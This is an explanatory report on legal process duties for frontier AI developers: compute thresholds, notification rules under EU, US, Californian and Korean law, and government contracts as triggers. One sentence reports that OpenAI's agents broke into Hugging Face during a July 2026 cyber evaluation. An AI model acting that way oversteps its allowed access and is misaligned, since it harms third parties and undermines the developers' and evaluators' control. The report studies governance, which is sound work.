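# Consultation, documentation and negotiation duties for frontier AI developers without a government veto

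## What a process duty without a veto is

A process duty legally requires someone to take a step, such as filing a document, asking for an opinion or negotiating, but leaves the final decision to them. Environmental, labour and merger law have relied on such duties for decades. Since 2023, governments have begun to place them on frontier developers, the companies that train, or have begun to train, an AI model above a legal threshold of computing power. Several of these rules give the regulator no veto, meaning no power to forbid or halt a project, whether by refusing approval or by a later order. The trigger is the fact that brings a company under the duty, such as the size of a training run or a government contract.

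The U.S. Department of Commerce's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), shows how such a duty would work. Suppose the rule were law and a company planned to start a training run in August that would take more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps usually counted to measure a model's size. The company would have to email the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by 15 April, when the quarterly notice covering plans up to 15 October is due. BIS would then send questions, which must cover the security of the training process, the ownership and protection of the model's weights (its numerical parameters) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 to correct an incomplete filing and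 seven to answer any follow-up question. It could start the run in August without BIS's approval.

BIS can never refuse a run. The rule sets no deadline for the bureau's questions and does not require the company to answer them before starting the run. If the company conceives a run on 20 April and starts it in May, the run would first appear in the 15 July notice, when it is already under way. The company must answer BIS's questions but does not have to respond to its advice. A stronger version would also require the company to record the regulator's advice and why it followed or rejected it, but the company could still go ahead with the run.

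The government wanted information for its own decisions. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), it needed to know how many companies were developing such models, and how safe and secure the models were, to judge whether the defence industry could rely on them and whether it needed public investment. BIS had already put similar questions to companies in a mandatory survey in January 2024.

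### The ladder of powers

Process duties differ in how much they involve a public authority in the company's decision. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, and only the last row gives the authority a veto.

| Step | What the company must do | What the regulator can do | What the regulator cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Put a document before the public | Read it and penalise a missing or false one | Demand more than the law lists |
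| Notification | Tell the regulator that a project is coming | Prepare, and watch for the project | Examine the reasons for it |
| Documentation | Record its analysis and hand it over | Inspect the reasoning and ask for missing parts | Dictate the conclusions |
| Consultation | Seek the regulator's view before deciding, and consider it | Put advice and objections on the record | Bind the company to the advice |
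| Good-faith negotiation | Bargain honestly towards an agreement | Propose terms and challenge sham bargaining | Impose terms |
| Waiting period | Hold the project for a fixed time after filing | Study the plan, persuade, or go to court under another law | Prolong the wait at will |
| Approval | Hold the project until the regulator agrees | Refuse | |

Frontier AI law so far falls mostly in the top rows. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and industry frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same core in all of them. The developer adopts a safety framework, which is its written rules for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. It publishes that framework, often in redacted form, assesses the risks of particular models and decides whether and when to apply mitigations. Scholars call this management-based regulation,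 in which the law requires a firm to analyse its risks and write a plan but lets the firm decide what the plan contains.

Consultation differs from documentation in that the regulator responds to the developer. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can open a formal exchange with a model provider, called a structured dialogue, before it uses its powers. A duty to negotiate goes further and requires an honest attempt to agree, but it does not require concessions. American labour law makes this distinction for employers and unions.

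A waiting period is the highest step without a veto, and the least stable. In American merger law, the parties to a large deal file and then wait, usually for 30 days, and an agency that wants to stop the deal has to persuade a court. If the agency could restart the clock whenever it liked, it would in effect have a veto. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also offers a 30-day window, for government review of developers' most cyber-capable models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the window is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. A company that skips the review breaks no law. Nor would a company break the law by ignoring the accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September 2026, although CNA's *US administration officials met with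 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) listed deadlines for it, with external auditors due by the end of December and minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027.

Under an approval rule, a project stays on hold if the regulator is silent, whereas under weaker duties it goes ahead. A law without an approval step still contains a veto if it pairs filing duties with a stop power, which lets the state halt training, internal use or release that is planned or under way. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, consists largely of transparency, audit and reporting duties, yet it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A draft bill from the AI developer Anthropic is a more borderline case. According to Baker Botts'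 *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge to halt it, and only for a short list of grave, near-term dangers. The state as a whole would therefore have a veto, though the department alone would not.

### Punishing a missing filing, and holding work until it arrives

A regulator without a veto may still have sanctions. For example, the law can provide for a fine if the company in the opening case never sends its April notice. The fine is for failing to send the notice, so it would be the same whether the training run was harmless or reckless. Once the company has paid the fine and sent the notice, it may carry out the run as planned.

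A law can also make the company stop work until it files. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments should halt training runs that fail to comply with set standards such as advance notice, and perhaps sanction the developers and data centres responsible. The company can end this kind of hold by filing, whereas only the authority can lift a veto, and it may decline to. People mistake the hold for a veto because it interrupts training.

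That distinction holds only if the authority checks whether a filing exists without judging its merits. The Commerce rule would have let BIS return an incomplete answer repeatedly, with 14 days for each revision. This power alone is a nuisance at most. But if it were combined with a hold on training, and officials could decide what counted as incomplete, BIS could delay a training run for as long as it disliked the plan. Legislators who want a hold without a veto therefore need a narrow test of completeness (whether the company has answered each listed question) and a time limit for applying it.

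### Where in a model's life a duty can attach

The company first plans the training run, deciding its size and securing the chips, electricity and data-centre space. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. This takes months and, as Belfield noted in 2024, a large fraction of a company's computing power. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and improves its skills through fine-tuning on selected data and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model inside the company, before or without public release, for instance to write code or run experiments. Release gives people outside the company the model or access to it.

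A duty can apply at any of these points. The Commerce notice applies at planning. Belfield suggests running evaluations during training to catch threats earlier. The Commerce questions about red-teaming apply once there is a model to test. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of December 2026, is one of the few proposals to name internal deployment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under the draft, government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external use. The public reports on new models in Anthropic's draft come at release.

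A duty that applies only at release does not cover training. By launch, the weights already exist and can be stolen, and the developer may have been using the model for months. Belfield points out that developers often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after deploying it. He calls this untenable where the capabilities can cause serious harm or where malicious actors can steal the model. A release duty also never applies to a model that the developer keeps in-house. The testing organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that July. A duty to file at a product's launch would not cover such a test.

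Early duties give an authority warning but little evidence, because nobody knows at the planning stage what the model will be able to do. The filing can contain only forecasts, test plans and a compute figure, which is a rough proxy for capability. An authority that wants both warning and evidence needs at least two filings, one before the training run and one after the tests. The Commerce rule would have provided both by requiring quarterly reports on plans and results.

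### End point, first step or substitute

Some legislators and companies think regulation should settle on process duties. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that the rules must keep pace "without undermining American innovation". He wants them to apply to the largest developers and to require transparency, independent evaluation and prompt incident reports. Supporters of this view can cite CSIS's finding that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. They can also argue that developers understand their systems better than officials do, so an official's refusal would often be a guess.

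Neither argument is conclusive. A bill's passage is weak evidence that it protects anyone, and CSIS itself describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum common denominator. Some of the view's supporters have also moved away from it. Obernolte's bill included an emergency stop power, and Anthropic, which had earlier offered legislators a disclosure-based framework, now proposes a halt by court order.

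A second group treats process duties as a first step towards approval. Belfield describes the sequence in most detail. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. As capabilities and risks grew, regulators would begin to require a risk assessment before the run, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like the safety cases that nuclear operators write. The assessment would cover expected capabilities and risks, information security and testing plans, and independent assessors would comment on it or carry it out themselves. In time, particular runs might need regulators' approval in advance, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do. A run should go ahead only if regulators were satisfied that the risk was low enough.

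Belfield builds three other duties up in the same way:

- Companies first describe their security to the government, and later meet stricter and more codified standards.
- Reports of large data centres grow into continuing usage reports, audits and perhaps inspections. An auditor might send cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a late response would suggest that the chip was busy on an undeclared run.
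- Companies first share their own safety tests. Independent bodies then test as well, and regulators may eventually decide whether to authorise a high-risk release.

Access to advanced chips would give companies a reason to accept oversight, since a company that refused could not assemble the hardware for a frontier run. Belfield expects the burden to stay light because only a few companies can attempt such runs, once or twice a year, and they already assess risk in their planning. He writes that the scheme would be much less compelling if computing power stopped driving progress or if developers could spread training across scattered sites.

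The case for regulating in stages holds even if the last stage is not government approval. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that policymakers start with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build the regulator's expertise. The regime would then probably become more rule-based. They reason that officials are now better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, likewise called the FRONTIER Act a "starting point" and asked for government tools to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Early filings would give a regulator the practice it needs for any of these steps. Belfield's "in time" sets no date for the later stages, and whether they ever follow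 is a political question.

A third group sees the missing veto as the whole problem. They argue that a company can report a danger without fixing it, and will continue if it has strong commercial reasons to. Rep. Pramila Jayapal wants to require AI companies to get permission to operate. She said of her proposal that "you have to obtain a public charter", in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her framework would also require federal approval before companies release high-risk systems. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the Ban Superintelligence Act would require permission from the start of development, with credentials from a new federal department needed for any work on "advanced" AI.

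Hashim and colleagues welcome the three main federal proposals of December 2026 for their "substance and force". Each would set up a system of evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. Advocates of a veto also want the testing and reporting that the other two groups want, because an official deciding whether to stop a model needs to know what it can do. But they argue that this information protects nobody unless someone outside the company can act on it in time. Under their preferred bill, the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. This gap means that for a year or more the secretary could halt a model before the system meant to inform that decision was fully in place.

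## Compute thresholds as the trigger

A law that requires companies to file documents or consult must first define which companies it covers. Most frontier AI rules do this by training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this measure, despite its weakness as a proxy for capability, because providers can work it out fairly easily. Whether it suits a duty that should apply before training depends on what the law counts as training compute and whether that includes planned operations as well as completed ones.

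### Counting the operations

For a large language model, the guidelines use this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) on which the model trains. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, about two in the forward pass, which makes a prediction, and about four in the backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P is the number of active parameters.

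Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines also let developers calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the guidelines' figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second at peak, half of it achieved), 50,000 chips would finish this run in about 45 days.

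The run passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the fifth day, about a tenth of the way through, and ends below the usual American threshold of 10^26. The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning, which adds a tenth more compute and brings the total to 1.056 × 10^26 FLOP. The model therefore crosses the American threshold only after pre-training has ended.

That extra tenth is realistic. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), post-training once took around 1% of the compute budget, but by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20%, and many expected the share to grow. The example would stay under 10^26 at 1% but reach 1.2 × 10^26 at 20%.

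If a law counts only the operations already performed, a duty at 10^26 cannot apply before this run. By the time the law covers the company, the weights exist and most of the money has been spent. A law can count planned operations instead, but then coverage depends on what the company intends. The company might honestly plan to stop at 9.6 × 10^25 and decide on more reinforcement learning only when early results look good. Forecasts are also imprecise. The European guidelines accept an error of 30% either way, which for this run means anything from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold. A threshold of 10^25 avoids this problem for a run of this size, since no plausible error would bring the forecast below it.

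### When each law begins to apply

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which makes it a model with systemic risk under the law. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of when "it becomes known that it will be met". Under the Commission's guidelines, the second alternative creates a duty at the planning stage. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, the guidelines say that a provider should estimate the total before starting the main pre-training run and notify the Commission if the estimate is over the threshold. Otherwise, the provider should keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model.

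The example company would therefore have to give notice based on its plan, but the notice could still arrive after training had begun. If the company settled its plan on 1 August and started training on 3 August, it could notify on 15 August, when more than a quarter of the run was complete. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and its power to fine began on 2 August 2026.

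A provider can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The argument cannot rely on safeguards the provider has added or plans to add, and the provider has to meet the obligations while the Commission considers it. The European trigger also depends on whether the provider plans to put the model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, putting a model on the market includes using it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The obligations might not apply to a model that a company keeps only for its own research.

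California's law applies later in the process. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. Computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward that total. If the example company planned its reinforcement learning from the outset, it would become a frontier developer on the first day of training. If it added that stage later, it would become one when it changed the plan. Either way, the law would not cover it while it was still planning the run. SB 53 also requires no filing when training starts, and the public report on a new model is due by the time of deployment.

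The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same phrase, "has trained, or initiated the training of", and also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but omits the words about intention. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Halfway through pre-training, the example company has initiated the training of a model that does not yet meet this definition. A court might count the planned total, because "initiated" would otherwise add almost nothing, but the bill does not specify this. Even if a court did, a company that newly qualifies for the bill's main duties would have at least 90 days to publish its safety framework, which is at least twice as long as the example company's pre-training takes.

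This matters much less for established developers. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 remains a frontier developer under both texts, so any standing duties already bind it when it plans the next model. The American threshold is therefore a tolerable test of which companies the law should cover, but it gives poor advance warning of a newcomer's first very large run.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and accounts of its trigger conflict. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists three criteria: training compute above 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says a model must meet all three. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) traces the 10^26 figure to a ministry notice about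 the law's planned enforcement decree. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the signed decree left out the safety provisions announced during drafting. If that is right, the figure may rest on official guidance alone.

The dispute has had little practical effect so far. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the Korean government believed no existing model anywhere met the criteria. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), and a company faces it only if it ignores a corrective order.

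| Rule | Compute threshold | When a company comes under it | Result for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | When it knows the model will pass the threshold | Notice due within two weeks of the estimate |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | When training starts, if it intends to pass the threshold | Covered from day one only if the plan included the reinforcement learning |
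| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 | When it "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model | Unclear until the total passes 10^26 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | About 10^26, plus two other criteria | When a trained system meets all three | Not covered before training |

### Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a trigger that applied at an earlier stage. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial readiness, to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. In September 2024, some months after its mandatory survey, the Commerce Department proposed the quarterly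 notices described in the opening example.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department had not finalized its proposed rule, so the quarterly reports never began. That same month, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) still listed the order among existing requirements to share information before training.

The survey went out under a statute that protects confidential business information, and the government published neither a list of the companies that answered nor a summary of their answers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any company declared a run above 10^26, or how close the forecasts came to the compute that companies used. That information would have been the best available evidence on whether a pre-training trigger works. Without it, the case for one rests largely on reasoning about how companies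 plan.

### What the count misses

The formula is simple, but the law has to define which operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run twice if it restarts the run from a saved copy, and whether an experimental technique that achieved nothing should count. The European Commission has answered some of these questions. Under its approach, providers leave out safety tests and failed experiments whose results they discard. They include the computing power used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model), even for samples they throw away.

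SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not mention synthetic data. Suppose a model the size of the one in the example generated six trillion tokens of training text, and the company kept only the best tenth. Generating text needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4.8 × 10^24 operations. By the Commission's method, pre-training would then total 1.008 × 10^26 operations before any reinforcement learning. On a narrow reading of the American texts, it would still be 9.6 × 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that differences like this could mean a model is covered in one state but not in another. They also expect companies to aim just below the threshold, and regulators to respond with audits that use up scarce expertise without making anyone safer.

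Distillation is a larger gap. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's skill for a fraction of the compute. The Commission's guidelines exclude the large model's training compute from the small model's total, because otherwise every small descendant of a frontier model would count as a frontier model itself. But this exclusion lets capable models stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed that year. A few months later o3-mini, also small, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

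Compute thresholds also miss improvements made after training. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when they have more time to think about a question, but no threshold counts the computing power this uses. Thresholds also leave out gains from the software that developers build around a model and from systems in which many small models work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models running in parallel are safer than one large model merely because each took less compute to train. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. However, the duties apply only once the provider learns of the designation, so it can't serve as a warning before training.

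As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and a fixed threshold at that level begins to cover models well behind the frontier. SB 1047 included a second condition to prevent this. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill would initially have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the training also cost more than $100 million at market prices. On the H100 figures above, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. At $1 it costs $56 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

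Better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous capability with fewer operations, and the threshold then misses it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware, but could only raise them. If a new method produced today's most dangerous capabilities at 5 × 10^25 operations, lowering the threshold to cover it would require new legislation. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction and add other benchmarks. California leaves changes to its legislature, with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether people can know before they begin training that the law will cover them.

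### Checking the figure from outside

All these rules depend on a compute figure that the developer calculates itself. A cloud provider could supply a second figure. According to the California Legislature's digest, SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. SB 53 has no such duty, though the yearly review must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

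A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented, for how long and at what peak speed. It may not know how much of that speed the customer achieved, or whether the chips trained one model or several. By the hardware formula, the 50,000 chips in the example run could have performed at most about 1.9 × 10^26 operations over 45 days. The provider could therefore tell a regulator that a run above 10^26 was possible, but not show that one had taken place. Its records would be more useful for exposing a company that falsely denied doing any training on that scale. If a developer owns its data centre, the regulator would have no such records unless the law also required the developer to report on the data centre.

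Belfield suggests checking a developer's figures against each other. Training time, compute and dataset size should be roughly in proportion, and together they should fit the capability the company expects. If they do not, the regulator has a reason to ask questions. Satellite images may also give outsiders some evidence, such as a cluster's gas turbines or its connection to a nearby power plant. These checks would make a large lie risky, but they are too coarse to show whether a run took 9.6 × 10^25 operations or 1.056 × 10^26.

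### How many developers each threshold catches

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so the counts are uncertain even for models already on sale. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it places "several orders of magnitude" above present training runs. This cannot be right, because the European guidelines estimate at least 10^23, only three orders of magnitude below the threshold, for most of their examples of models with around one billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 both passed 10^26. The Korean government's belief that no model meets its own test is easier to defend, because that test has two criteria besides compute.

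The number of companies above 10^26 is therefore probably small but not zero. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in July 2025. They were not counting by compute, but their figure is a sensible upper range for the number of firms above the American threshold at that date. Among companies that sell in Europe, the 10^25 threshold must cover at least as many as 10^26 would, and it also covers developers a generation behind. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. That list would provide a better count than any outside estimate.

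### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead of the model. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare AI with banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. American law regulates many such firms according to their size. It regulates medicines individually, but a medicine changes little after it leaves the factory.

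Some of the risks they have in mind do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might combine models that are harmless separately but dangerous together. They also reject a trigger based on dangerous capabilities, because it would reward a company for not looking for such capabilities.

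For a duty that applies before training, the company trigger is easier to use than a compute threshold because a developer knows its budget long before it knows its final compute total, and last year's accounts do not change when it adds a round of reinforcement learning. Legislators can also follow spending more easily than training methods, and a high enough threshold exempts start-ups. However, the company trigger misses a small company with a dangerous model. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and California might then need another law.

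The existing texts combine the two approaches. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California State Assembly's analysis records that legislators raised this figure from $100 million to answer opponents of the bill. The FRONTIER Act adds spending, and counts a company's affiliates so that it cannot split itself up to escape:

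| Tier | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI development spending over the past 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both figures for a tier and must also have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The tiers therefore narrow the compute trigger without extending it to developers below the threshold. A developer that spent $20 billion on models just below the threshold would stay outside the law. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors and begun an enormous run but sold almost nothing would also stay outside it, because it would fail the revenue test. The bill counts only past spending, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause also counts planned spending and would cover that laboratory in the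 year it drew up its budget.

Their trigger determines which companies must act, but not when. A company that spends $1 billion a year trains many models, most of them small experiments, so a duty to notify before training also needs a test for which runs it covers. A threshold of 10^25 operations of planned training compute would work. It is low enough that forecasting errors would seldom exempt a frontier run, and the spending test would still exempt smaller developers.

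## Government contracts and public support as the trigger

A government can also make a process duty a condition of buying, funding, lending or leasing something. The agreement triggers the duty, so nobody has to define a frontier model or count the computing operations used to train it, and a company can avoid the duty by declining the deal. Federal money or a federal permit similarly triggers historic preservation review in the United States. For AI, the deal could be a lease of public land for a data centre, a research grant, time on a public computing cluster or a purchase of AI services. A federal scheme to lease land for data centres came closest to covering the training of frontier models, but President Trump cancelled it within months.

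### Leasing public land

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, in his last week in office. It directed the defence and energy secretaries each to look for at least three federal sites to lease to companies for "frontier AI data centers", meaning centres capable of producing models that roughly match or surpass the state of the art. Its terms applied to any company that took a site, so it needed no FLOP threshold.

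The first duties applied to applicants. A company had to submit a plan for the frontier training it proposed to do at the site, and another for the site's security. If it won, its lease would require it to:

- follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including the protection of model weights;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the Commerce Department, on joint research and evaluations of models that the company developed, ran or stored at the site;
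- report who was investing in the site and in the models operating there;
- take part in regular assessments of what the models meant for national security.

These terms covered training as well as the finished product. The evaluation agreement also covered models the company had trained elsewhere but ran at the site. None of the ten lease terms in the order let the government halt a training run, although officials would have chosen the tenants and could have restricted particular investors on national security grounds.

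The scheme's main weakness was timing. Companies would have described their training plans in the spring of 2025, more than two and a half years before the data centres had to reach full capacity, when they could hardly have known even the size of a run. The lease terms did not require them to give notice again before each run. Later information would have had to come through the evaluation agreement, for which the order set no timetable.

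The offer was also modest. Tenants would have paid fair market value for the land, plus the cost of environmental reviews and new power lines. In return, they would have received a site the government had already screened and a planned route to the federal permits. A developer with a good private site could have trained its models there and avoided the duties.

Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Construction was meant to start the following January, so no company trained a model in a data centre built under these terms. His replacement order, in the Federal Register (2025), planned to offer data-centre builders more generous terms, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what they produce. Such support would give the government more bargaining power than offering land at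 market price, but the new order did not use it to secure model evaluations.

### Research grants and public computers

A condition on public funding can extend to work that the government does not fund. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. Under the 2024 version, an institution that accepts any NIH money for such research must follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA work, including privately funded projects. If it does not, the NIH can suspend or end its funding.

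The institution must set up a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two with no other connection to the institution. Many experiments need the committee's approval before they start. For a lower-risk class, the scientist need only notify the committee when work begins. A few dangerous experiments also need approval from the NIH. The rules therefore include a veto, usually held by the institution's own committee.

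The guidelines do not bind private laboratories that receive no NIH money. They encourage these laboratories to comply voluntarily, and some companies do set up committees. Local law also covers some of these laboratories. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the research.

Conditions in a federal AI contract could apply as broadly as those in an NIH grant. A developer that sold anything to an agency would have to file a notice before every large training run, whoever the model was for. It could not avoid this by moving the run to another site, as it could have under Biden's order. However, universities find it hard to do without NIH grants, whereas frontier developers raise their money from investors and customers.

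Access to public computers also gives the government little leverage over frontier developers. Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. At half of peak speed, it would need about 43 days to perform 10^25 operations and about 14 months for 10^26. Conditions on access could bind academic groups and start-ups, but a developer that trains above the American threshold of 10^26 operations needs a much larger cluster.

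### What agencies require when they buy AI

Purchase terms mostly concern the product. An April 2025 memorandum (M-25-22) from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, directs agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Under the Office's December 2025 memorandum (M-26-04), agencies that buy large language models must obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy and a model card or similar document summarising how the vendor trained and tested the model. The contract therefore triggers a documentation duty, but that duty covers an existing model and doesn't require the vendor to notify the agency about its next one.

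California has started to add its own contract terms. In March 2026 the governor ordered officials to draft certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The certifications would cover vendors' policies and products, but not their training plans.

Agencies could also use contracts to strengthen Trump's voluntary 30-day review of new models, although that review would still come after training. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Industry executives quoted in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* expected customers, including government agencies, to treat participation as an unofficial requirement. An agency could make the requirement official by buying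 only models that had been through the review. Trump's order rules out using the review to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, but a purchase condition would arguably be neither, since a company could skip the review and still sell to other customers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A powerful buyer can also push a developer to loosen its safeguards. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users of its Claude model permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see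 how the military used the model.

That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

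On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Formal supply-chain risk designations followed in March under two statutes.

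The government then sought similar terms more widely. In March the General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing schemes, proposed a contract clause that would let agencies use a vendor's AI for any lawful government purpose. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* connects this requirement with the Anthropic dispute. The requirement gives the government a veto over changes to a system in use, but the developer may still train any system and sell it to others.

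Under the same memorandum, agencies must end contracts and subcontracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum also offers developers joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff and other security support, but only if they are "willing". It does not require developers to file anything about a training run.

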